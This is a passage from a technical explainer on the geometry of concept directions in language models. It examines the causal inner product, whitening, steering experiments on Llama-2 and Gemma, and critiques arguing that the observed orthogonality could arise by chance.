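| Four words, equal weights | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Without "reine" | (3, 0) | 0.50 |
| With an added comma at (2, −1) | (1.94, −0.28) | 0.43 |
| Weights of 30% each for "king", "queen" and "roi", 10% for "reine" | (2.22, −1.11) | 0.25 |
| Without subtracting the average | (1.33, −2.67) | −0.50 |
| With 0.1 added to both diagonal entries | (1.71, −1.22) | 0.14 |

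If "reine" has no token of its own, the formula returns a multiple of (1, 0), the direction that makes the output French as well as female. A single word has far less influence in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but the gaps in a real vocabulary are not random. For example, a vocabulary built mostly from English text tends to split rarer words in other languages into several tokens. The remaining words may then be correlated in ways that the concepts are not.

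The comma represents the many tokens that have no value for either concept. Real vocabularies contain punctuation, numbers and word fragments, and each counts as much as "king". The assumption that a French word is no more likely than an English one to be female is plausible for whole words, but it is much less clear what it means for fragments.

Weighting tokens by how often people use them would reduce the influence of rare fragments. But separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text, as Park and colleagues note, and the weights would carry over any such correlations. In the table, "roi" is more frequent than "reine", and this is enough to tilt the steering vector towards French. Equal weights avoid the correlations in how people use words, but not those in the vocabulary itself.

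*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) provides some evidence on how much these choices matter in real models. It studies how concept directions from the residual streams of 17 models are distributed over the principal axes of the unembedding vectors, using a score that is negative if a direction lies mainly along axes with low variance. The average score was −0.275 with a covariance computed from a language-specific subset of tokens and −0.274 with one computed from the full vocabulary. Weighting tokens by frequency changed it to −0.350, whereas subtracting the average vector changed it only to −0.288. So frequency weighting visibly changes the geometry, and the other choices have little effect. The score does not measure orthogonality between concepts, so this is only indirect evidence about the causal inner product.

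A covariance can also weight each token by the probability the model assigns it in a particular context. Park and colleagues take this approach in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, which leads to a different steering method.

### What happens when the covariance is hard to invert?

Inverting the covariance matrix magnifies the directions in which word vectors vary least. The condition number of the matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, measures how uneven this magnification is. Acharya and colleagues report condition numbers for 18 models, ranging from about 2,600 for Qwen3-0.6B to 280,000 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The value is about 27,000 for Llama-3.1-8B and 160,000 for the two Gemma 2 models. They define the matrix without subtracting the average vector and add a small number to its diagonal, so these values only roughly indicate the condition number of the matrix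 that Park and colleagues invert.

When the covariance matrix has a condition number of 10,000, multiplying by its inverse magnifies the component along the lowest-variance axis 10,000 times as much as the component along the highest-variance axis. Suppose the average of a few word pairs has a correct component of 1 along the highest-variance axis and an error of 0.01 along the lowest. After the multiplication, the error is 100 times as large as the correct component.

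The risk is greater if a concept's word differences lie mainly along high-variance axes, because the steering vector then depends heavily on their small components along the other axes. Acharya and colleagues found this tendency in four models. Their score averaged about 0.07 for word-pair differences and −0.10 for differences between random tokens. With 4 or 11 word pairs per concept, a researcher may estimate the main components well but the small ones badly.

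The usual remedy is to add a small number τ, called a ridge term, to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it. This makes the computation more stable by limiting how much the inverse can magnify any direction. Acharya and colleagues use τ = 0.1. The last row of the table shows that, with the same value in the four-word model, steering towards female now also makes the output slightly more French. The size of this error depends on the coordinates. In the whitened version of the model, the covariance is the identity matrix, so adding 0.1 to its diagonal leaves gender and language orthogonal and causes no error. With a ridge term, two versions of a model with identical predictions can therefore again give different angles.

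## What did the tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma find?

Park and colleagues ran four tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 (2023). They checked whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction, whether separable concepts have orthogonal directions, whether a direction can classify texts, and whether adding the matching context-side direction changes only the intended concept. They repeated the orthogonality test on Google's Gemma-2B (2024). They report nearly all the results as plots, without error rates or other summary statistics.

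The tests cover 27 concepts and 641 word pairs.

| Type of concept | Examples | Number of concepts | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms | add ⇒ adding | 6 | 27 to 47 |
| Derived words | begin ⇒ beginner, able ⇒ unable | 6 | 5 to 18 |
| Other grammar | album ⇒ albums, bad ⇒ worse, he ⇒ his | 4 | 4 to 63 |
| Meaning | actor ⇒ actress, Austria ⇒ Vienna, ant ⇒ black | 5 | 11 to 21 |
| Capitalisation and word frequency | always ⇒ Always, bad ⇒ terrible | 2 | 32 to 34 |
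| Language | ami ⇒ Freund | 4 | 22 to 46 |

Park and colleagues took the pairs for 18 concepts from BATS, the analogy test set of Gladkova and colleagues. ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight more, and the pairs of countries and capitals came from a published list. Sixteen of the 27 concepts concern grammar or word formation, so we can't infer from the results what share of all concepts have a direction.

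### Do the word pairs share a direction?

For each word pair, Park and colleagues estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs, then used the causal inner product to project the difference between the two words onto that direction. For comparison, they projected the difference between the words in each of 100,000 random pairs onto the concept's direction.

Leaving out the tested pair matters because some concepts have few pairs. Suppose the four differences for pronoun⇒possessive had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other. They would have no direction in common, but each would still have a cosine of 0.5 with the average of all four. Each difference's cosine with the average of the other three would correctly be 0.

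For 26 of the 27 concepts, the real pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, whose 13 pairs, such as "bus" and "seats", showed no common direction.

Park and colleagues don't explain this failure. One possible reason is that the words for the parts of different things have little in common. Capitals are all city names and colours are all colour words, so a step from countries to cities, or from things to colours, can have a consistent direction even if it doesn't lead to the right city or colour. The estimated direction for country⇒capital is the average capital vector minus the average country vector, so it doesn't depend on which capital is paired with which country. Comparisons with random pairs such as "volcano" and "wrote" cannot rule out this explanation, but comparisons with shuffled pairs such as "Japan" and "Paris"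 could.

The test is also easier to pass than the analogy questions for which Gladkova and colleagues designed BATS. A pair passes if its difference points in roughly the right direction, whereas an analogy question requires the sum of the vectors to be closer to the right word than to any other.

Tokenisation adds noise because several words share tokens such as "est". This noise probably makes true word pairs look less parallel, so it can't easily explain the 26 successes.

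### Are separable concepts orthogonal?

Next, Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heat map. Each direction has length 1 under this inner product, so the values run from 0 for orthogonal directions to 1 for parallel ones. Most were close to 0, and the larger ones were mainly in two blocks, one for concepts involving verbs and the other for languages.

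These blocks have a geometric explanation. If French, German and Spanish were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the absolute cosine between any two sides would be 0.5. If English were that same distance from each of them, the four languages would form a regular tetrahedron, in which edges that don't share a corner are orthogonal. The heat map roughly matches this pattern. English⇒French has a high inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, and a near-zero inner product with German⇒Spanish.

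The theory does not predict that last value. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish are not causally separable under the original definition, because no word can be both French and German. The relevant comparisons are between separable concepts, such as gender and language. The plot suggests that most of these are nearly orthogonal, but Park and colleagues did not score it against a list of separable pairs.

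One deviation was that the direction for capitalisation overlapped with every language direction except French⇒Spanish. This fits the languages' spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns and English only proper nouns, while French and Spanish have similar rules. So in a real vocabulary, a capital letter gives some information about a word's language, contrary to the statistical assumption behind the inverse-covariance formula.

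### How did the ordinary dot product compare?

The heat map supports the causal inner product only if it looks better than one made with the ordinary dot product (the Euclidean inner product). For Llama-2, the difference was smaller than Park and colleagues had expected, because most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product too. Their conference poster doesn't mention that this surprised them, and it says that the causal version "clearly improves" on the ordinary one, a claim they also make in the paper.

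They give two examples of improvement in Llama-2:

- The direction from frequent to infrequent words had large ordinary inner products with many separable concepts, and much smaller causal ones.
- English⇒French had low ordinary inner products with the other three language concepts. Its causal inner products with the two that involve French were high.

The first example is evidence for the theory, which requires separable concepts to be orthogonal. The second is weaker evidence, because the theory doesn't predict the angle between inseparable concepts, and that angle depends partly on the choice of D, which is a convention.

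Park and colleagues suggest that the initial weights or a side effect of training may have given Llama-2's word vectors almost the same variance in every direction. The inverse covariance would then be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the two inner products would give nearly the same angles. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* offers some support. It plots the singular values of the centred table of word vectors for the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The plotted values, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal axes, fall in a narrow range. However, the plot omits the lowest and highest 1% of the values, and the inverse covariance magnifies the lowest ones most.

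In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected the relations between concepts, but the ordinary dot product did not. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of inner product matters in practice. It also shows that angles can be uninformative even in a model like Gemma, which uses the same table for its starting and unembedding vectors and so determines the angles between them.

Park and colleagues think the shared table may explain the failure, because it could make the origin of the word vectors meaningful. That explanation seems incomplete, since they estimate each concept's direction from differences between word vectors, and moving the origin doesn't change these differences. If the shared table is responsible, it must also affect how the word vectors are spread out, perhaps by giving some directions much more variance than others.

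### Can a direction between words classify texts?

The measurement theorem predicts that the dot product of a context vector with the French⇒Spanish direction will be negative if the model is likely to output a French word next and positive if it is likely to output a Spanish one. To test this, Park and colleagues took passages of random length from Wikipedia, 218 in French and 214 in Spanish. Each passage stopped just before a word from a list of French–Spanish translation pairs, such as "musique" and "música". The passages themselves were not translations of each other.

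The two groups separated as predicted, but the male⇒female direction did not separate them. Park and colleagues also tried all 27 directions on these passages and on a set of 209 English and 231 French ones.

This test is stricter in one respect than the test for an ordinary linear probe, because the researchers did not fit weights or a threshold to the passages.

The result is also partly guaranteed. A competent model gives "musique" a higher probability than "música" in the middle of a French article, so the context vector must have a negative dot product with the vector for "música" minus the vector for "musique". Beyond that, the test shows that one average of 35 word differences works across many texts and next words. It doesn't show that the direction would identify the language of a text whose next token is a number or a comma.

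The histogram comparison also does not test the causal inner product. The choice of inner product affects only the length assigned to the direction, so the histograms would separate equally well with any other inner product.

### Does steering change only the intended concept?

For the last test, Park and colleagues used the inverse-covariance formula to turn word directions into steering vectors, written λ̄. They had ChatGPT-4 write texts that should continue with "king", such as "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary", and kept 15 for which "king" was the model's top prediction. They then added αλ̄ to the context vector, raised α from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

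Steering towards female raised the log-odds of "queen" and hardly changed those of "King". Steering towards upper case raised the log-odds of "King" and hardly changed those of "queen". Steering from French to Spanish had little effect on either. The intervention theorem predicts these results.

The plotted changes contain less independent evidence than 15 texts suggest, because a vector added at the last layer changes the log-odds by the same amount in every text. For "queen" against "king", the change is

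α λ̄(W) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α γ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

This is α times the causal inner product of the concept's direction with the vector from "king" to "queen", the same kind of projection as in the test of word pairs. You can calculate it from the table of word vectors without running the model. For "King" versus "king", the calculation is closely related to the heat map's entry for gender and capitalisation.

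Park and colleagues also give no sign of having left "king" and "queen" out when they estimated the gender direction for this test. They use the two words as an example of a male⇒female pair. If the pair was among the 11 that defined the direction, including it made the test more likely to succeed.

The most likely next words do depend on the text. The table shows the top five after "Long live the" as the strength of the gender vector increases.

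| Strength α | Most likely | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | King | Queen | queen | (underscore) |
| 0.1 | Queen | queen | king | King | (underscore) |
| 0.2 | queen | Queen | (underscore) | lady | king |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |

The steering vector's boosts to token scores have a standard deviation of 1 across the vocabulary, so at a strength of 0.4 a typical token's score changes by about 0.4. "Queen" can still overtake "king" because the difference between their vectors has a large component along the gender direction. The intervention theorem does not guarantee that "queen" will rank first, because a word outside the pair could have scored higher.

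That happened in one of the two other texts for which Park and colleagues list the top words. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at full strength was "woman", with "queen" second. At a strength of 0.2, the most likely word was "her", which they count as reflecting the concept. But "her" was already fourth without steering, probably as the first token of "hereditary". Since the two words share that token, the vector may have made the model more likely to begin "hereditary".

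The remaining text was "The prince matured and eventually became the". Without steering, the five most likely next tokens included "em" and "r", which Park and colleagues read as the beginnings of words such as "emperor" and "ruler". The token "queen" ranked first only once the steering strength reached 0.3. At full strength, the top five were "queen", "woman", "lady", "wife" and "em".

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* reports a later experiment on the same model, with steering vectors that did not come from the formula. The researchers fed Llama-2 single words followed by a space, recorded the last-layer vector at the space, and took the difference within each word pair. They then scaled the differences to the same length and added them up. In the same 15 texts, the resulting vectors for gender and capitalisation changed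 the log-odds in the intended direction, but the one for French⇒Spanish had little effect.

This suggests that differences between contexts can produce usable context-side directions, which the original experiments did not test. It does not confirm the inverse-covariance formula, because the paper does not compare its vectors with those the formula gives. Another common method, principal component analysis, failed on the same data. Its vectors moved the log-odds the wrong way for gender and capitalisation, possibly only because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Its French⇒Spanish vector also pushed the output towards upper case, which reversing the sign would not fix.

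### Do newer models give the same results?

Lee and colleagues point out that success in Llama-2 is not evidence about other models, because different data or a different architecture may produce different vectors. The closest replication is *When Language Representations Interact*, a June 2026 workshop paper that applies versions of all four tests to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. It covers the 28 contrasts between pairs of eight European languages, four Germanic and four Romance, and three concepts that do not involve language.

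With the tested pair left out, male⇒female again separated cleanly from random pairs in Qwen3-4B. Most language contrasts separated partially. The signal was weakest for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish, though still stronger than for random words. Some of the difference may come from the word lists, because the researchers used a bilingual dictionary for English, German, French and Spanish and Google Translate for the other four languages.

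In the heat map, most pairs of language contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The paper treats such contrasts as causally separable, which its looser definition allows. Under the original definition they are inseparable, so this result extends the tetrahedron pattern to more languages but doesn't test the prediction about separable concepts. As in Llama-2, directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation. The paper claims that the causal inner product reduces the overlap between languages, but none of its heat maps shows the ordinary dot product for comparison.

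In the classification test, French⇒Spanish and other directions involving either language separated French from Spanish passages, while male⇒female and German⇒English did not. Italian⇒Portuguese, a harder comparison than gender, also separated them to some extent. Someone using that direction to monitor whether a text was Italian or Portuguese would therefore also pick up differences between French and Spanish.

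Steering shifted the log-odds in the expected direction in all three models, but it gave little control over the text they then generated. The results varied with the language pair, tokenisation and context. The weak control over whole texts is the more informative finding, because a steady change in log-odds follows from the softmax formula once the direction has the right sign.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reused the original 27 sets of word pairs in a related test on models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, and later on Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1. For each concept, they computed the difference between the model's internal vectors for the paired words and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. They scaled the differences and the classifier weights to length 1, then took the dot product of every concept's difference with every concept's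 weights. If each classifier responds only to its own concept, the resulting table should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They report that the table came close to this in all the families.

This test is closer to the lemma that links the two kinds of direction than to the heat map, because it multiplies displacements by probes and doesn't need the causal inner product. The diagonal is weak evidence because the classifiers learned from the same word pairs that supplied the differences. The small off-diagonal values are less impressive than they look, since two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to orthogonal.

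## Does near-orthogonality reflect meaning, or does whitening produce it?

In Llama-2, most separable concepts have nearly orthogonal directions under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts. But chance alone would produce almost the same result, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and whitening strengthens the effect. Critics raised this objection in 2024 against a second paper from the same group, which extended the theory from pairs such as male and female to categories such as animals.

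### Categories as vectors with a length

"Animal" has no counterpart the way "king" has "queen", so Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, define a concept by the set of tokens that have an attribute. One concept is subordinate to another if its tokens are a subset of the other's, as mammal words are a subset of animal words. The contrast between mammals and birds is also subordinate to "animal". Park and colleagues work in whitened coordinates, where the same vector can be used to measure and steer a concept, and write g(y) for the whitened vector of token y.

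A vector represents "animal" if adding it to any context vector raises the probability of an animal word but does not change any concept that is separable from "animal" or subordinate to it. Adding the vector must therefore not make birds more likely relative to mammals.

This condition fixes the dot products. Take any two animal words, such as "cat" and "dog". The contrast between them is subordinate to "animal", so adding the vector must not change their log-odds, and both words must have the same dot product with it. The same argument applies to any two words that are not animals. Park and colleagues then shift the origin to make the value for non-animals zero, and scale the vector so that

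ℓ(animal) · g(y) = ‖ℓ(animal)‖² for every animal word y, and 0 for every other token.

Every animal word then projects exactly onto the tip of the vector, so the vector's length has a meaning as well as its direction. Commas and word fragments count as "not animal", so for such features the definition also settles what happens to tokens outside the word pairs, which the earlier theory left open. Adding the vector multiplies the odds of an animal word against all other tokens by the same factor in every context.

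Suppose all mammal words are at (2, 0), all bird words at (0, 2) and all other tokens at (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is (1, 1). Its dot product with each animal word is 2, which is also its squared length. Adding this vector multiplies the odds of an animal word by e², about 7.4, without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird words. The vector for "mammal" is (2, 0).

The paper's main theorem says that the step from a category to one of its subcategories is orthogonal to the category's own vector:

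ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

In the example, (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. The mammal vector here is an average of the vectors for mammal words. Each of those vectors has a dot product of ‖ℓ(animal)‖² with the animal vector, so their average does too. Subtracting the animal vector's dot product with itself, which is also ‖ℓ(animal)‖², leaves zero. By the theorem, the animal vector is also orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors, and the step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the step from "mammal" to "dog".

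A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, is represented by the shape whose corners are the alternatives' vectors. If the model can divide probability among the k alternatives in every possible way, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. The simplex need not be regular, because its corners only have to span k − 1 dimensions.

### The WordNet tests

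Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and found largely similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

To estimate a category's vector, they averaged the whitened vectors of its words and multiplied the average by the inverse of those vectors' covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which the words differ most. They then scaled the result to match the length of the average vector's projection onto it.

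They fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. For most categories, the held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vocabulary, giving each token another token's vector, the held-out members' scores also fell to around 0.

They also steered with the vectors. The table shows how much a step of length 1 changed the log-odds between two words, averaged over all pairs of words from the two categories, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

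| Steering vector | Change within the same contrast | Subordinate contrast | Change within the subordinate contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages in the last column show that steering from plants to animals barely changes the log-odds between mammals and reptiles as groups, but it changes the log-odds between individual mammals and reptiles about as much as between random tokens. The standard deviation of 1.22 means that steering commonly multiplies or divides the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by about 3. In whitened coordinates, a step of length 1 changes token scores with a standard deviation of 1 across the vocabulary, so the log-odds between two random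 tokens would change with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

The large changes in the second column need a random baseline too, because Park and colleagues measured them on the same words they used to estimate the vectors. If two lists each contain N random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, steering from the average of one list to the average of the other changes the log-odds by an average of √(2 × 2,048 / N), or 64/√N, even though the lists have no meaning. The average change is 6.4 for lists of 100 words and 9.1 for lists of 50. The held-out test is much better evidence than these changes that "animal" has a vector.

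### Ordering concepts by their attributes

These tests define a category by listing its members, whereas *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines it by attributes. For example, a bird might be anything that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle might be any bird that can also hunt. Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ that divide the space in two, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d ≥ τ. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute shrinks the region, so "eagle" lies inside "bird".

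The resulting order is a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a largest common subconcept (their meet) and a smallest common superconcept (their join). Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice, but so does any yes/no table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random. The proof therefore leaves open the more important question of whether a model's vectors reproduce the right table.

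Xiong took objects from five parts of WordNet and had GPT-4o list attributes for them and decide which objects had each one. The object vectors came from the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, averaged over the tokens of each name so that names of several tokens, such as "German shepherd", could be included. Fitted attribute directions recovered GPT-4o's assignments with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 69.7% to 83.2%. Random directions scored 45% to 50%, and a simpler method based on averages scored 50% to 68%. Scores were higher for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition.

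The attribute profiles also predicted which concepts contain which others, with F1 scores from 57.1% to 77.1%. They scored higher than the averages in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. The exception was plants in Mistral-7B, where the profiles scored 57.1% and the averages 60.5%.

The examples of meets are less convincing. Nothing is both a dog and a wolf, but the ten best candidates for their meet include "hound", "terrier" and "beagle", which are all dogs. For "eagle" and "falcon", the candidates include "hawk" and "osprey", which are neither. The vectors evidently carry a lot of information about attributes, but the meet behaves more like a measure of similarity than a logical "and".

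### Nonsense categories

Critics of the animal results objected that the same method gives the same geometry for words that don't form a category. Lee and colleagues credit this objection to Golechha and Nandi (2024) and to a longer analysis later that year by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues. The critics ran the original code on five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. The plots showed the same right angles for these lists as for the animals, and the lists' vectors also formed simplices. Even random, untrained word vectors gave similar plots for the animal words.

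The simplices are the easiest part to explain, because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions they almost never do. So we learn almost nothing about language from the shape itself. The theory makes a more specific prediction, that the words of each category cluster at a corner.

Nonsense lists can appear to do that as well. If we average 100 random vectors in whitened Gemma coordinates, the 100 vectors project onto the direction of their average at about √(2,048 / 100), or 4.5, while the rest of the vocabulary is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A plot would show a compact group far from everything else, but only because we computed the direction from those same vectors. A new word added to the nonsense list would project to about 0. The held-out test checks for this by projecting words that weren't used to compute the direction, and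 most of the WordNet categories passed it.

Right angles need more careful interpretation, because chance and whitening both produce them. Chance alone is enough to explain them for most pairs of directions. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64 (0.016) in Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions and 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048. With random directions, the largest value among the 351 pairs of concepts in the Llama-2 heat map would typically be only about 0.05, so the map would look blank on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

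### What whitening guarantees

With a small enough vocabulary, whitening would erase all differences in similarity between words. Suppose there are n = d + 1 words in general position, which means that they do not fit into a flat space of fewer than d dimensions. Write their whitened vectors as the rows of a table with n rows and d columns. By the definition of whitening, every column has average 0 and variance 1, and every pair of columns has covariance 0. Add one more column filled with ones and divide the whole table by √n. The result is a square table whose n columns have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The rows of such a table have the same property, so for any two different words

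(xᵢ · xⱼ + 1) / n = 0, and therefore xᵢ · xⱼ = −1,

while each word has a squared length of n − 1. All the words are now equally far apart and form a regular simplex. In two dimensions, "cat", "dog" and "carburettor" would become the corners of an equilateral triangle, however close "cat" and "dog" had been before. With fewer than d + 1 words, the same happens within the smaller space that they span.

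In this extreme case, the difference between the vectors of any two words would be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors of any other two, whatever the words meant.

Real vocabularies are far from this extreme. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, almost eight times d + 1, and Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. Whitening still imposes a weaker rule. For any word vector x, the average of (x · xⱼ)² over the whole vocabulary equals ‖x‖², because the whitened vectors have identity covariance. If they all have about the same length, the squared cosines between one word and the whole vocabulary must add up to about 32,000/4,096, or 7.8, in Llama-2. The word itself contributes 1, which leaves 6.8 for the other 31,999 words. In Gemma-2B, 124 is left for the other words.

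This total of squared cosines is the same for a trained model and a random one. Whitening therefore guarantees that most words are nearly orthogonal, but training determines how the total is distributed. In a random version of Llama-2, it is spread roughly evenly, with a cosine of about 0.015 per word. In a trained model, 27 related words with a cosine of 0.5 each could account for nearly all of it, leaving the other cosines close to zero. So evidence that the geometry reflects meaning comes from the few large cosines rather than the many small ones.

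Whitening can also make a heat map look better for reasons unrelated to concepts. As an invented example, suppose that ten of Gemma's 2,048 axes carried half of the variance of the unwhitened vectors. The differences between random word vectors would then point largely along those ten axes, and the cosine between two such differences would typically have a magnitude of 0.16. Whitening would reduce this to 0.02. Something similar may have happened in Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product produced a clean heat map and the ordinary dot product did not.

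If the directions for gender and language have a cosine of zero, steering along the gender direction can change the gender of the next word without changing its language, whatever the cause of the orthogonality. But steering along a meaningless direction would usually have just as little effect on language, so the absence of side effects doesn't show that the model represents gender and language separately.

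### Steps that share an endpoint

The large values in the Llama-2 heat map formed two blocks, one for concepts involving verbs and one for languages. Independent random directions would not produce such blocks, but the way the concepts are defined could.

Let f, g and s be the vectors of a French, a German and a Spanish word, and suppose they are random, with equal length L and right angles between them. The steps from French to German and from French to Spanish are g − f and s − f. Their dot product is

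(g − f) · (s − f) = g · s − g · f − f · s + f · f = L²,

and each step has a squared length of 2L², so the cosine is 0.5. It is this large only because both steps subtract the same French word. French⇒German and German⇒Spanish have a cosine of −0.5 for a similar reason, and the heat map, which shows absolute values, would display it as 0.5.

A concept's direction is an average over many word pairs, so the result depends on how many words the lists have in common. For random vectors, if one list has n₁ pairs, the other has n₂ and they share m French words, the cosine is

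m / (2√(n₁n₂)).

The cosine is 0.5 if the two lists of French words are identical and 0 if they share no words. The language lists for Llama-2 had between 22 and 46 pairs. If a list of 46 pairs contained every French word from a list of 22, the cosine would be 0.35.

A value of 0.5 can also arise when the lists share no words. If the words of each language have something in common in the model, the average positions of the languages can form the equilateral triangle described earlier. This requires the word vectors to contain real information about language, and the test that left out one word pair at a time gave good evidence that they do.

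So the blocks probably reflect languages and verb forms to some extent. But they are weak evidence of how the model relates one contrast to another, because the differences between any few groups spaced about equally far apart would give similar values.

The overlap between capitalisation and the language directions, an exception to orthogonality, is better evidence of meaning than the hundreds of small values around it, because chance would not produce a pattern that fits the languages' spelling rules so well.

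### The reply and the new controls

The critics also argued that the method gives implausible results for real words. They said the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" should point in opposite directions because the words are opposites, but the plots showed them at right angles.

The reply was that some contexts, such as "She was overcome with", should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so a vector for one need not make the other less likely. One of the paper's authors also pointed out that the critics' plot used a vector for emotions in general but none for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, the cosine was 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference between the two vectors.

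The reply is convincing on this point. Under the theory, sadness and joy are two kinds of emotion, as mammals and birds are two kinds of animal. Their vectors should therefore share a component, which is consistent with a small positive cosine. The critics worried that such vectors make it impossible to steer in both directions, but a researcher can replace sadness with joy by adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector.

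The revised paper adds several control experiments for the parent–child theorem to address the nonsense categories. Each measures the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. Under the theorem, this cosine should be 0, and it was close to 0 for the WordNet categories.

When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, the cosine moved far from 0. They took this as a sign that high dimensions alone do not explain the result. But if the vector for "mammal" is orthogonal to an unrelated vector r of the same length, the step from r to "mammal" has a cosine of −0.71 with r, because the step contains −r. Lee and colleagues also conclude that this contrast mostly reflects the random vector's nonzero length.

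Shuffling the vocabulary was a harder test, and the result counted against the theorem. The word lists stayed the same but each token was given another token's vector, and the parent's vector was still orthogonal to the step from parent to child. Park and colleagues explain this by noting that a child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose the shuffled vectors are orthogonal, each with squared length d, and the parent has N words. The average of those words has squared length d/N. Its dot product with the average of any subset is also d/N, so the difference between the two averages is orthogonal to the parent's average. This would also hold for a "category" made up of "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

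There is an even more general reason why the test is easy to pass. If category vectors are plain averages and the children together make up the parent, then the average of the children, weighted by size, is the parent. The weighted average of the steps from parent to child is therefore zero, and so is the weighted average of their dot products with the parent. That holds for any vectors and any grouping, so only the scatter around zero could carry information. (The paper's estimator is not a plain average, but Park and colleagues describe it as similar to one.)

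To break the subset relation, they then drew 70% of the words for each category independently, so a child's sample contained words missing from the parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors and fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

Random vectors should give a value of about this size. With 70% samples, the parent's average has a squared length of d/(0.7N), while its dot product with the child's average is still about d/N. The dot product of parent and step is therefore negative. If the parent has three times as many words as the child, the cosine is −0.19. Real categories can avoid this error if their words share a large component, because a different sample of animal words then gives nearly the same animal vector.

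Independent sampling distinguishes real categories from nonsense, but it seems to detect that the words of a category have something in common, which the held-out test had already shown more directly. Independent sampling is weak support for the orthogonality itself.

The results for siblings are more convincing. If "mammal" and "bird" share an animal component, their vectors should be similar, and categories that are close in WordNet did have similar vectors in Gemma-2B. Shuffling removed the similarity between siblings but not the similarity between parents and children, which have words in common.

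### The hierarchy without whitening

Other evidence for a real hierarchy does not depend on whitening. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text. In their tree of organisms, the average strength of this association falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step.

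They prove that when words form a symmetric tree, the main axes of variation in word vectors computed from such counts run from coarse distinctions to fine ones. For example, apart from an axis on which all the words have the same sign, the leading axis separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They then sampled trees of 15 nouns from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and measured how well the predicted axes matched the real ones. The match was much better than with shuffled labels, both for word vectors built from co-occurrence counts and for Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. They report similar conclusions for Gemma with and without whitening.

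Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that parent and step were not orthogonal without whitening. The two results suggest that the hierarchy is in the word vectors themselves, but that the right angles depend on the choice of coordinates.

Nava and Wyart also calculated the parent–child cosine for vectors derived only from their formula for co-occurrence. As in Gemma, it was close to 0 but not exactly 0. They conclude that the pattern need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their comparison with shuffled parents has the same weakness as the comparison with random parents, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the vectors derived from the formula reproduce the pattern with no steering requirement built in.

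### Tests on which chance and theory disagree

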